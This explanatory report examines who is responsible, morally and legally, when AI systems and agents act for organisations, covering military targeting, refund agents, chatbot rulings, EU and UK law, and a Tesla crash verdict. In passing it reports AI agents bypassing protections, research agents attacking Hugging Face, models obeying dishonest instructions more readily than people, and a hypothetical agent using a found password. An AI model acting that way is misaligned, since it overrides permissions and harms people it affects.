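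US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a platform built on Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the military's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the recommended targets. Some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the specialists' role.

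The companies deny or play down their part. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, and said a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the decision, but this was his own assessment and not a finding.

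A person may well have made the decision, but that doesn't settle most of the question of who is responsible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked in parallel. Bloomberg's sources said that target lists that once took hours of work now took minutes. Someone who approved the school as a target could have caught the error only with recent information about the site and enough time to look at it.

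If the press reports are right, several groups of people could have prevented the strike, including those who maintained the outdated record, those who designed the system's display, the commanders who set the pace, and the officials who reduced the civilian-harm team. Blaming only the person who approved the target could create a moral crumple zone, but nobody would be held responsible if the blame fell only on the software.

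It is also uncertain how much difference the AI made. Outdated records could have led to the same strike without it. In 1988, with no AI involved, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm quoted by O'Connor, says such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

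The Pentagon has the best evidence and has not published it. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress called for the results in July. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release them. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor. This is a gap in public accountability that no AI system caused, whether or not there is also a gap in culpability.

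### Does delegation make people less honest?

The people who delegated in the examples so far may have been careless, but they did not intend to do wrong. A manager could also use an AI agent to get a dishonest result without having to ask for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

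In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could cheat by reporting a six when they had rolled a two. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

- When people reported for themselves, about 95% were honest.
- When they wrote explicit rules for the machine, such as what to report for each number, about 75% were honest.
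- When they chose the examples from which the machine would learn, honesty was lower than with explicit rules but higher than with a general goal.
- When they set a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, only 12–16% were honest.

The likely explanation is that a vague instruction lets people benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. The pattern was the same whether people had to use the machine or chose to.

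Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model to carry out. The models were far more likely than the human agents to obey a fully dishonest instruction. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating in the prompt reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The exact rates apply to anonymous participants playing for small sums, and newer models may refuse more often. But the result suggests a risk for the retailer. A manager who would never tell an employee to reject valid claims might tell an AI agent to "keep refund costs down by 20%". If the agent rejects valid claims, the manager can say that nobody ordered it to. The retailer should therefore treat a target as an instruction and hold the manager who set it accountable for its predictable effects.

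### Whom do observers blame?

People who delegate to a machine may escape some of the blame. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

Companies may benefit in the same way. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sexism in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Applicants lose the same jobs either way, so a company that judged its hiring software by the number of complaints would underestimate the harm.

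The person operating a machine can be blamed more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both made errors, participants blamed the human driver more than the machine. This fits Elish's account, because the operator in a moral crumple zone has usually made some mistake too.

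Together, these experiments suggest that an AI system can reduce blame for the people who decided to use it but not for its operator. However, none of them tested both effects in one case. Most also asked about invented stories in which participants knew exactly who had done what, whereas in a real organisation the first difficulty is finding that out.

### Responsibility along a chain of agents

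Working out who is responsible becomes harder when AI agents pass work to one another. Suppose a retailer's refund agent asks a courier company's agent whether a parcel arrived. The courier's agent sends a photograph of a doorstep to a third company's image-reading agent, which mistakes a similar door for the customer's. The refund agent then refuses her claim, although she never received the parcel.

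If five agents in a chain each make an independent error in 1% of cases, about 5% of cases contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵). Each company can truthfully say that its own agent is right 99% of the time. The head of customer service, who started the chain, can't reasonably inspect the agents that the courier's subcontractors use.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for chains of delegation. These are points, agreed in advance by contract, at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, without passing it on, or stop and ask the person who started the chain to renew its authority.

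An agent owns nothing and can't compensate anybody, so in practice a company would have to accept liability on its behalf. With a firebreak at the courier company, the courier would have to compensate the retailer for the wrong answer, whichever subcontractor caused it. The retailer would not have to investigate the image-reading agent, and the courier would have good reason to choose its subcontractors carefully. But the retailer would have little protection if the courier couldn't pay.

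Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. They also suggest signed payment mandates, which limit the possible loss by letting an agent spend only up to a fixed ceiling. Nobody could tell from a mandate whether the work was good. Asking for authority at every step would cause approval fatigue, so firebreaks make most sense where work passes to another company or an action becomes irreversible. The proposal is conceptual, and no trial has tested whether companies would accept such terms.

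A firebreak also needs a reliable record of who delegated what to whom. For each consequential action, the system should record the person whose authority started the chain, every transfer from one agent to another, and the limits attached to each transfer. It should record goals and targets as well as rules, because Köbis and colleagues found the most dishonesty where people set only a goal. It should also record which evidence the agent used and how old that evidence was, which would matter a great deal in a case like Minab. Robodebt is a reason to record warnings too, with the name of a person who has to answer each one in writing.

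A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody has changed its entries, but the organisation still has to choose what to record. When a person approves an action, the record should include what they saw, how long they had and whether they could refuse. If the retailer's log contains only the supervisor's name and the time of her click, it will make her look responsible for a decision she had 72 seconds to check.

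## Who is legally liable when an AI system acts for an organisation?

A customer who wants her money back claims against the retailer. In most cases she doesn't have to prove which employee was at fault, or whether a person or an AI agent refused her. She seldom needs to know how long a supervisor had to check the refund, even if a log can show that it was 72 seconds.

### Why the claim is not against the AI agent

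Only a legal person can be liable. A legal person is someone or something that can own property, owe debts and appear in court. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software isn't, so the refund agent couldn't own money and a court couldn't order it to pay. Lawyers, unlike engineers, use "agent" to mean a person who acts on behalf of another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, excludes computer programs from that definition and treats them as instruments of the people who use them.

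Some lawyers would make an AI system a legal person, as a company is, with its own compulsory insurance. Victims would then have one defendant, even when five firms along a chain each deny fault. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, and the Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality as an option in a 2025 discussion paper. The main objection is that legal personhood could shield the people who profit. A retailer could give its agent €1,000 in assets and leave larger customer claims unpaid, and fining the agent would not make anybody more careful. More than 150 specialists opposed the Parliament's idea in an open letter, and Utah passed a law in 2024 against granting AI legal personhood. For now, the objection seems stronger than the case for personhood, because lawmakers can require the deployer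 to buy the same insurance without creating a new kind of person.

### Attributing the agent's acts to the retailer

Two invented cases show how the deployer can become liable. In one, the refund agent wrongly refuses a €64 refund for a cracked kettle. In the other, the service agent that answers customers' messages tells a shopper that she can return a €900 television within 60 days for a full refund, although the retailer's policy allows only 30.

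An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. This rule, called vicarious liability, is hard to apply to software because it assumes that the employee has committed a wrong, which a program can't do in law. A court can reach the same result more simply by treating the agent's output as the retailer's own act, as it would a wrong price on a web page. On that view, the retailer itself refused the kettle refund and promised the television refund.

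Cases where the agent exceeds its mandate are harder. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects US courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the conduct. The retailer authorised its service agent to grant only €50, so it might deny authorising a €900 promise. But when a human employee exceeds a private limit, customers can usually rely on the authority the business appears to have given. The shopper can't see the authorisation record, and the retailer invited her to ask about refunds in that chat window. If courts apply the same reasoning to software, an internal limit will protect the retailer only if the customer knew about it or a control stopped the agent from exceeding it.

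### Contracts made by software

The law accepted automated contracts long before AI agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did.

The claim over the wrongly refused kettle doesn't depend on this rule, because the sale already created the retailer's obligations, and the retailer breaks them whether or not it tested the agent carefully. If the shopper bought the television because of the 60-day promise, she can argue that the promise was part of the deal. If the agent made the promise a week after she paid, a common-law court may find that she gave nothing in return for it, which usually makes a promise unenforceable. Many other legal systems don't require her to have given something in return.

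A customer can't always hold the retailer to a mistake, either. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange that led one trading program to sell to others at about 250 times the market price. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades, which the court held was a breach of contract. In law, a program can't know anything, so the judges considered what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the software. He had not been trying to profit from anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood.

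That approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it works less well for an AI agent, whose developer may never have thought about refunds. The UN's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which countries can choose to adopt, instead focuses on what the other party knew. That party can't rely on an automated action if they knew, or should have known, that the deployer could not reasonably have expected it. A fraudster who manipulates the service agent into promising €900 for the kettle would therefore get nothing extra, but a shopper who believed a plausible answer about television returns could rely on it.

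### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must show that the retailer owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused her loss. Some US courts assess the standard with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a second employee needs two hours, at a cost of €50, to compare the agent's instructions with the current returns policy. If there is a 5% chance that the instructions omit something and 300 customers wrongly lose €60 each as a result, the expected loss is 0.05 × €18,000 = €900, so skipping the check is careless. Reviewing all of the agent's refusals might cost €1,250 a month and prevent €600 of loss. Skipping that review would not be negligent on this test, but each wrongly refused customer could still claim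 under her contract.

Courts in England and the US also hesitate to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence, except when someone reasonably relies on a careless statement. The television promise fits this exception much better than the kettle refusal. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

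### Consumer, discrimination and competition law

Regulators can act against the retailer even if no customer sues.

| Area of law | Refund wrongly refused | Refund wrongly promised |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The retailer denies a right that the law gives the buyer | The promise may be misleading if it leads someone to buy |
| Discrimination | The agent refuses one ethnic group more often, and the retailer can't justify its method | The agent offers generous exceptions mainly to one group |
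| Competition | Rivals coordinate strict refund terms through shared software | Rivals use shared software to agree a ceiling on goodwill payments |

Consumer law is the most immediate risk. An online buyer in the EU can generally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so an agent that demands proof of damage during that period would deny her that right. In the UK, the CMA warns that a business could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For a retailer with a turnover of €100 million, that is up to €10 million, far more than the €18,000 that the 300 refused customers lost. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, although the consumer law it explains is.

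Discrimination can be unlawful even if nobody intends it. Suppose the agent treats a shared entrance as a sign of fraud, and most of the city's recent immigrants live in blocks of flats. The retailer would have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It can check for unequal effects beforehand by comparing refusal rates for similar claims in different districts.

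A breach of competition law usually requires some form of coordination between companies. The DRCF warns that agents may learn to coordinate whether or not their developers or deployers intended this, and current law may not cover rivals whose systems merely adapt to one another. Companies that use a shared system, however, can be found to have coordinated through it. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies used the same booking platform, whose administrator sent them a message about capping discounts at 3% and built the cap into the platform. The EU Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. A retailer whose software supplier announces a ceiling on goodwill payments for all its clients should therefore object in writing.

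### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a wrong promise by an automated system concerns less than C$1,000. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, even if he had already travelled. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied, and learned that the airline did not accept claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

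Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes online. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its site.

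Rivers rejected both arguments in February 2024. The airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

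The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the airline presented a weak case. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them and gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Because the claim rested on negligence, a company that could show that it tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors promptly might do better. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent that issues a refund and then tries to reclaim it would raise different questions.

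### Rulings since *Moffatt*

Decisions from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve other kinds of claim, but several test the same ideas. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received public money. The court treated a statement on Grok's social media account as xAI's own, much as Rivers had treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's.

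By contrast, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters lost partly because OpenAI had warned users about such errors and the journalist had not believed the accusation. This outcome is compatible with Moffatt's, because Moffatt relied on an airline's account of its own policy, while the journalist was using a general tool and could see from the lawsuit itself that the answer was wrong. If the retailer has made its chat window the main place to ask about refunds, a small warning that "AI may make mistakes" would probably not help it much.

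In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. According to PYMNTS, the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be directly liable as an agent of the employers that used the software. The employers would still have their own legal duties even if Workday were found liable.

An agent may also need more than the permission of the person it serves. In March 2026, a US federal court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts, although the account holders had asked it to. According to PYMNTS, the court found that the agent also needed Amazon's permission, and the case had reached the Ninth Circuit appeals court by June. If the retailer's refund agent used a customer's password to look up her parcel on a courier's website, the courier could bring a claim against the retailer even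 though the customer had agreed.

### "The agent did it"

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have rejected the argument that an AI system's autonomy excuses the organisation using it. In the UK, the DRCF said in its March 2026 foresight paper that an organisation's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous its agent is. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) that, according to the same paper, a retail assistant could raise concerns for all four of the DRCF's member regulators at once. A wrong refund decision could concern the CMA, while the customer's photographs and address would concern the ICO, the data protection regulator.

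On 30 October 2026 the four regulators followed this with a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that bring such agents to market. A claim against the retailer may come from one of these agents. If a customer's agent mistakenly accepts a €20 voucher for the €64 kettle, the retailer may think the matter is closed, while the customer may have a complaint against the company that supplied her agent. The retailer can avoid some of these disputes by asking the customer herself to confirm any settlement below her legal entitlement.

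The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections. Its technology director, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The regulator had found nobody in breach, and it conceded that the way developers train large models makes compliance with data protection law technically difficult. It has asked for evidence on AI agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code.

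In the US, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson set out a similar view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson compared an AI agent to a tool that follows instructions, and argued that describing agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability. Ferguson does not want new laws yet and intends to enforce existing ones, including Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, a commentator, infers that companies will need records of who authorised a task and within what limits, though the speech has no legal force by itself.

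Ferguson has been more cautious about penalising companies that make general tools. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing software could generate fake reviews, arguing that the agency should not penalise a developer because others might misuse its product. The FTC withdrew the order in 2025 after he became chair. His two positions are consistent if liability falls mainly on whoever uses the tool for a particular purpose, which for refunds is the retailer.

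California has put part of this principle into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue, so the claimant still has to prove every other part of her case. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame another person or company.

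The foreseeability argument could restore part of the banned defence. A retailer that can't argue "the agent acted by itself" may argue that "no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do that". Courts will have to decide how specific the foresight must be. The argument will rarely work if it is enough to foresee that agents sometimes misapply a returns policy, but it will often work if the retailer must have foreseen the particular error. The broader reading of foreseeability fits the statute's purpose better, because unexpected errors are what people mean when they describe an AI system as autonomous.

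Laws that depend on intention remain a problem despite AB 316. The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for instance, requires that a person intentionally access a computer without permission. If the refund agent finds a supplier's password in an old file and uses it, there may be no employee who intended the access. Intention was less of a problem in Perplexity's case, because people had built and directed its agent to enter Amazon's site. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same difficulty for the White House, which prefers lawsuits to new rules although experts doubt that US law covers agents that go out of control.

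### A right not to face a machine alone

The rules described so far treat a decision by software like any other decision. European data protection law also restricts automated decisions specifically. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

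Wrongly refusing a €64 refund probably has too small an effect for Article 22 to apply, though the customer could argue that the refusal has a legal effect because it denies her a legal right. Closing her account could more easily qualify, especially if she also uses it to sell goods for a living. Promising a refund rarely raises the issue, because the customer has nothing to contest unless the retailer withdraws the promise.

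In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA, which understood the score, would have owed the woman no explanation under these rules, while the bank that formally made the decision would have known little about the score.

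The court looked at what actually determined the outcome, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. If a fraud-detection company scores a retailer's customers and the retailer's staff close nearly every account with a high score, the scoring company may be making decisions under Article 22. The court didn't specify how often the client must follow the score, so the two companies should record how often staff depart from it and why.

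Other courts have examined the human reviewer's role. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. A court could reach the same conclusion about the retailer, whose supervisor has 72 seconds and only the agent's summary.

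A person affected by such a decision can also demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The retailer therefore cannot simply tell a customer whose account was closed that the model decided.

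The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with more permissive rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a rushed sign-off may not be enough to avoid these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the EU version of Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal has no effect until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

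### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act adds duties that depend on how risky a use is. Its list of high-risk uses would include software that screens the retailer's job applicants or decides whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, but it does not include the refund agent.

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's part in it. Deployers that breach their duties can be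 fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for most companies, whichever is higher).

The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This list covers most of what a reviewer needs, but omits time. A court could treat time as part of "support", and a deployer would be unwise to assume otherwise. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias.

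These duties are not yet enforceable for most uses. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Until then, the GDPR and discrimination law are the main protections for job applicants. The Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation, although a court might treat a breach as evidence that a deployer was careless.

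### Is it fair to make the deployer pay?

This can seem harsh on a small retailer that buys an agent it cannot inspect and doesn't know how the developer trained the model or why an update changed how the model interprets a date. The DRCF recognises this as a problem of many hands, and the law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's concern that autonomy and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

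Defenders of deployer liability reply that the retailer chose the task, the €200 limit and the level of checking, and keeps the savings. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that responsibility will fall on those who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. The law has made employers answer for their employees for centuries, even though employers can't inspect an employee's mind either. Liability also gives the retailer a reason to refuse an agent it can't test, or to give that agent less authority.

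The comparison with employees fails when many organisations use the same model. Suppose an update makes refund agents at 1,000 retailers misread dates, and each retailer's customers lose a combined €18,000, for a total of €18 million. If each retailer ran a €1,250 trial to find the fault, together they would spend €1.25 million, whereas the developer might find it once for €50,000. The developer should therefore have the strongest incentive to prevent that loss. But the retailer should have the strongest incentive to prevent losses from the extended returns period that its analyst left out, because no developer could have known about it.

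But a customer with a cracked kettle shouldn't have to find out which kind of fault it was before she gets her €64. She should be able to claim the whole amount from the retailer, which took her money, has her order on file and is easy to find. That is fair to the retailer only if it can recover losses caused by the model from the company that could have prevented them. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that contracts between businesses and vendors can divide the loss but don't bind consumers or regulators. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees of €12,000, the retailer would still bear €6,000 of an €18,000 loss it could not have prevented.

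## When does the loss pass to the developer, the vendor or an insurer?

A retailer that has compensated its customers can try to recover the money from the companies that built and sold its AI agent, or from an insurer. Its contract with the vendor will usually matter more than any statute, because product liability law mainly protects injured people rather than companies that lose money.

### Software as a product in EU law

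Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) classes software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An agent that a vendor put on the market in 2025 stays under the old rules, although a substantial later change would probably bring it under the new ones.

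The manufacturer is the company that develops the software or sells it under its own name. If a vendor builds an agent on another company's model and the model is defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company. A retailer that builds an agent for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used professionally.

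| What happens | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A prescribing system wrongly renews an anticoagulant, and the patient has a serious bleed | Yes |
| An agent permanently deletes a family's private files | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| An agent deletes a car-rental firm's bookings | No: the victim is a company and the data are professional |
| The refund agent refuses a valid €64 claim | No: the loss is purely financial |
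| The refund agent refuses one ethnic group more often | No: discrimination isn't enough by itself |
| The refund agent pays €500,000 to fraudsters | No: the victim is a company and the loss is purely financial |

The Directive leaves other legal claims intact, so the customer can still demand her €64 under her contract with the retailer. People who use their own agents may find it harder to recover lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login will be responsible for any money it loses.

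### How a victim proves a defect

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, and can't avoid liability by listing every possible failure in a warning.

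The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. That would be difficult for a patient who bled after an AI system renewed her anticoagulant, because the company has the records and even its engineers may not be able to explain the model's answer. The Directive helps her in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the system was defective.
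- The court also presumes a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the bleed if such a defect typically causes bleeding.
- If the evidence is too complex for her to prove the defect or the causal link, she only has to show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works.

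The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, though member states may remove this defence for some products. National courts will have to decide whether the defect is the model's particular error, which a developer might argue nobody could have discovered, or its general tendency to make such errors, which the developer probably knew about. The second reading fits better with the rule on unexpected behaviour.

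Victims will claim under national law, which each member state must bring into line with the Directive by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The courts would apply the existing national law, interpreting it as far as possible to fit the Directive.

### The liability rules that the Commission withdrew

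The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have given people who had to prove fault access to evidence, and let courts presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped with harms outside the product rules, such as discrimination, where national law already allowed compensation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

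Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The comparison is slightly misleading because the new product rules already treat an AI system that injures someone much like a faulty charger.

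The remaining gap mainly concerns financial loss and systems that have not yet been released. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes a debate about harm before commercial deployment. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the Directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The Directive would therefore probably not have applied to the OpenAI research agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face also couldn't have claimed under the Directive because it is a company.

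### *Benavides v. Tesla*: dividing the blame for a crash

Courts have more experience of dividing losses between users and manufacturers in road accidents. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

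In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports compensatory damages of about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

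The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features: a geofence to stop drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The geofence would have worked much like an enforcement point, by imposing a limit that otherwise depended on the driver.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla object that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The groups also warn that companies will leave out new safety technology if adding one feature obliges them to add others. This warning is more convincing for automatic braking, which can stop a car for a hazard that isn't there, than for a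 geofence, which would only have switched off Autopilot where it was unsuitable. Electrek argues that Tesla's marketing had led McGee to trust the system too much.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Stempel, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

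The EU's new Directive would divide compensation differently, because it doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. If a court found a car defective in a similar case, the victims could claim all of their compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the driver for his share. On the Florida figures, that share would be about $86 million, which few drivers could pay, so the manufacturer, rather than the victims, would bear most of the shortfall. The Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, though, so Tesla could still have paid less overall.

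### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who is responsible if a self-driving vehicle crashes. It lets the government authorise vehicles that pass a safety test to drive themselves. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", isn't criminally liable for how the car drives. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for that instead. The user loses this protection if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed.

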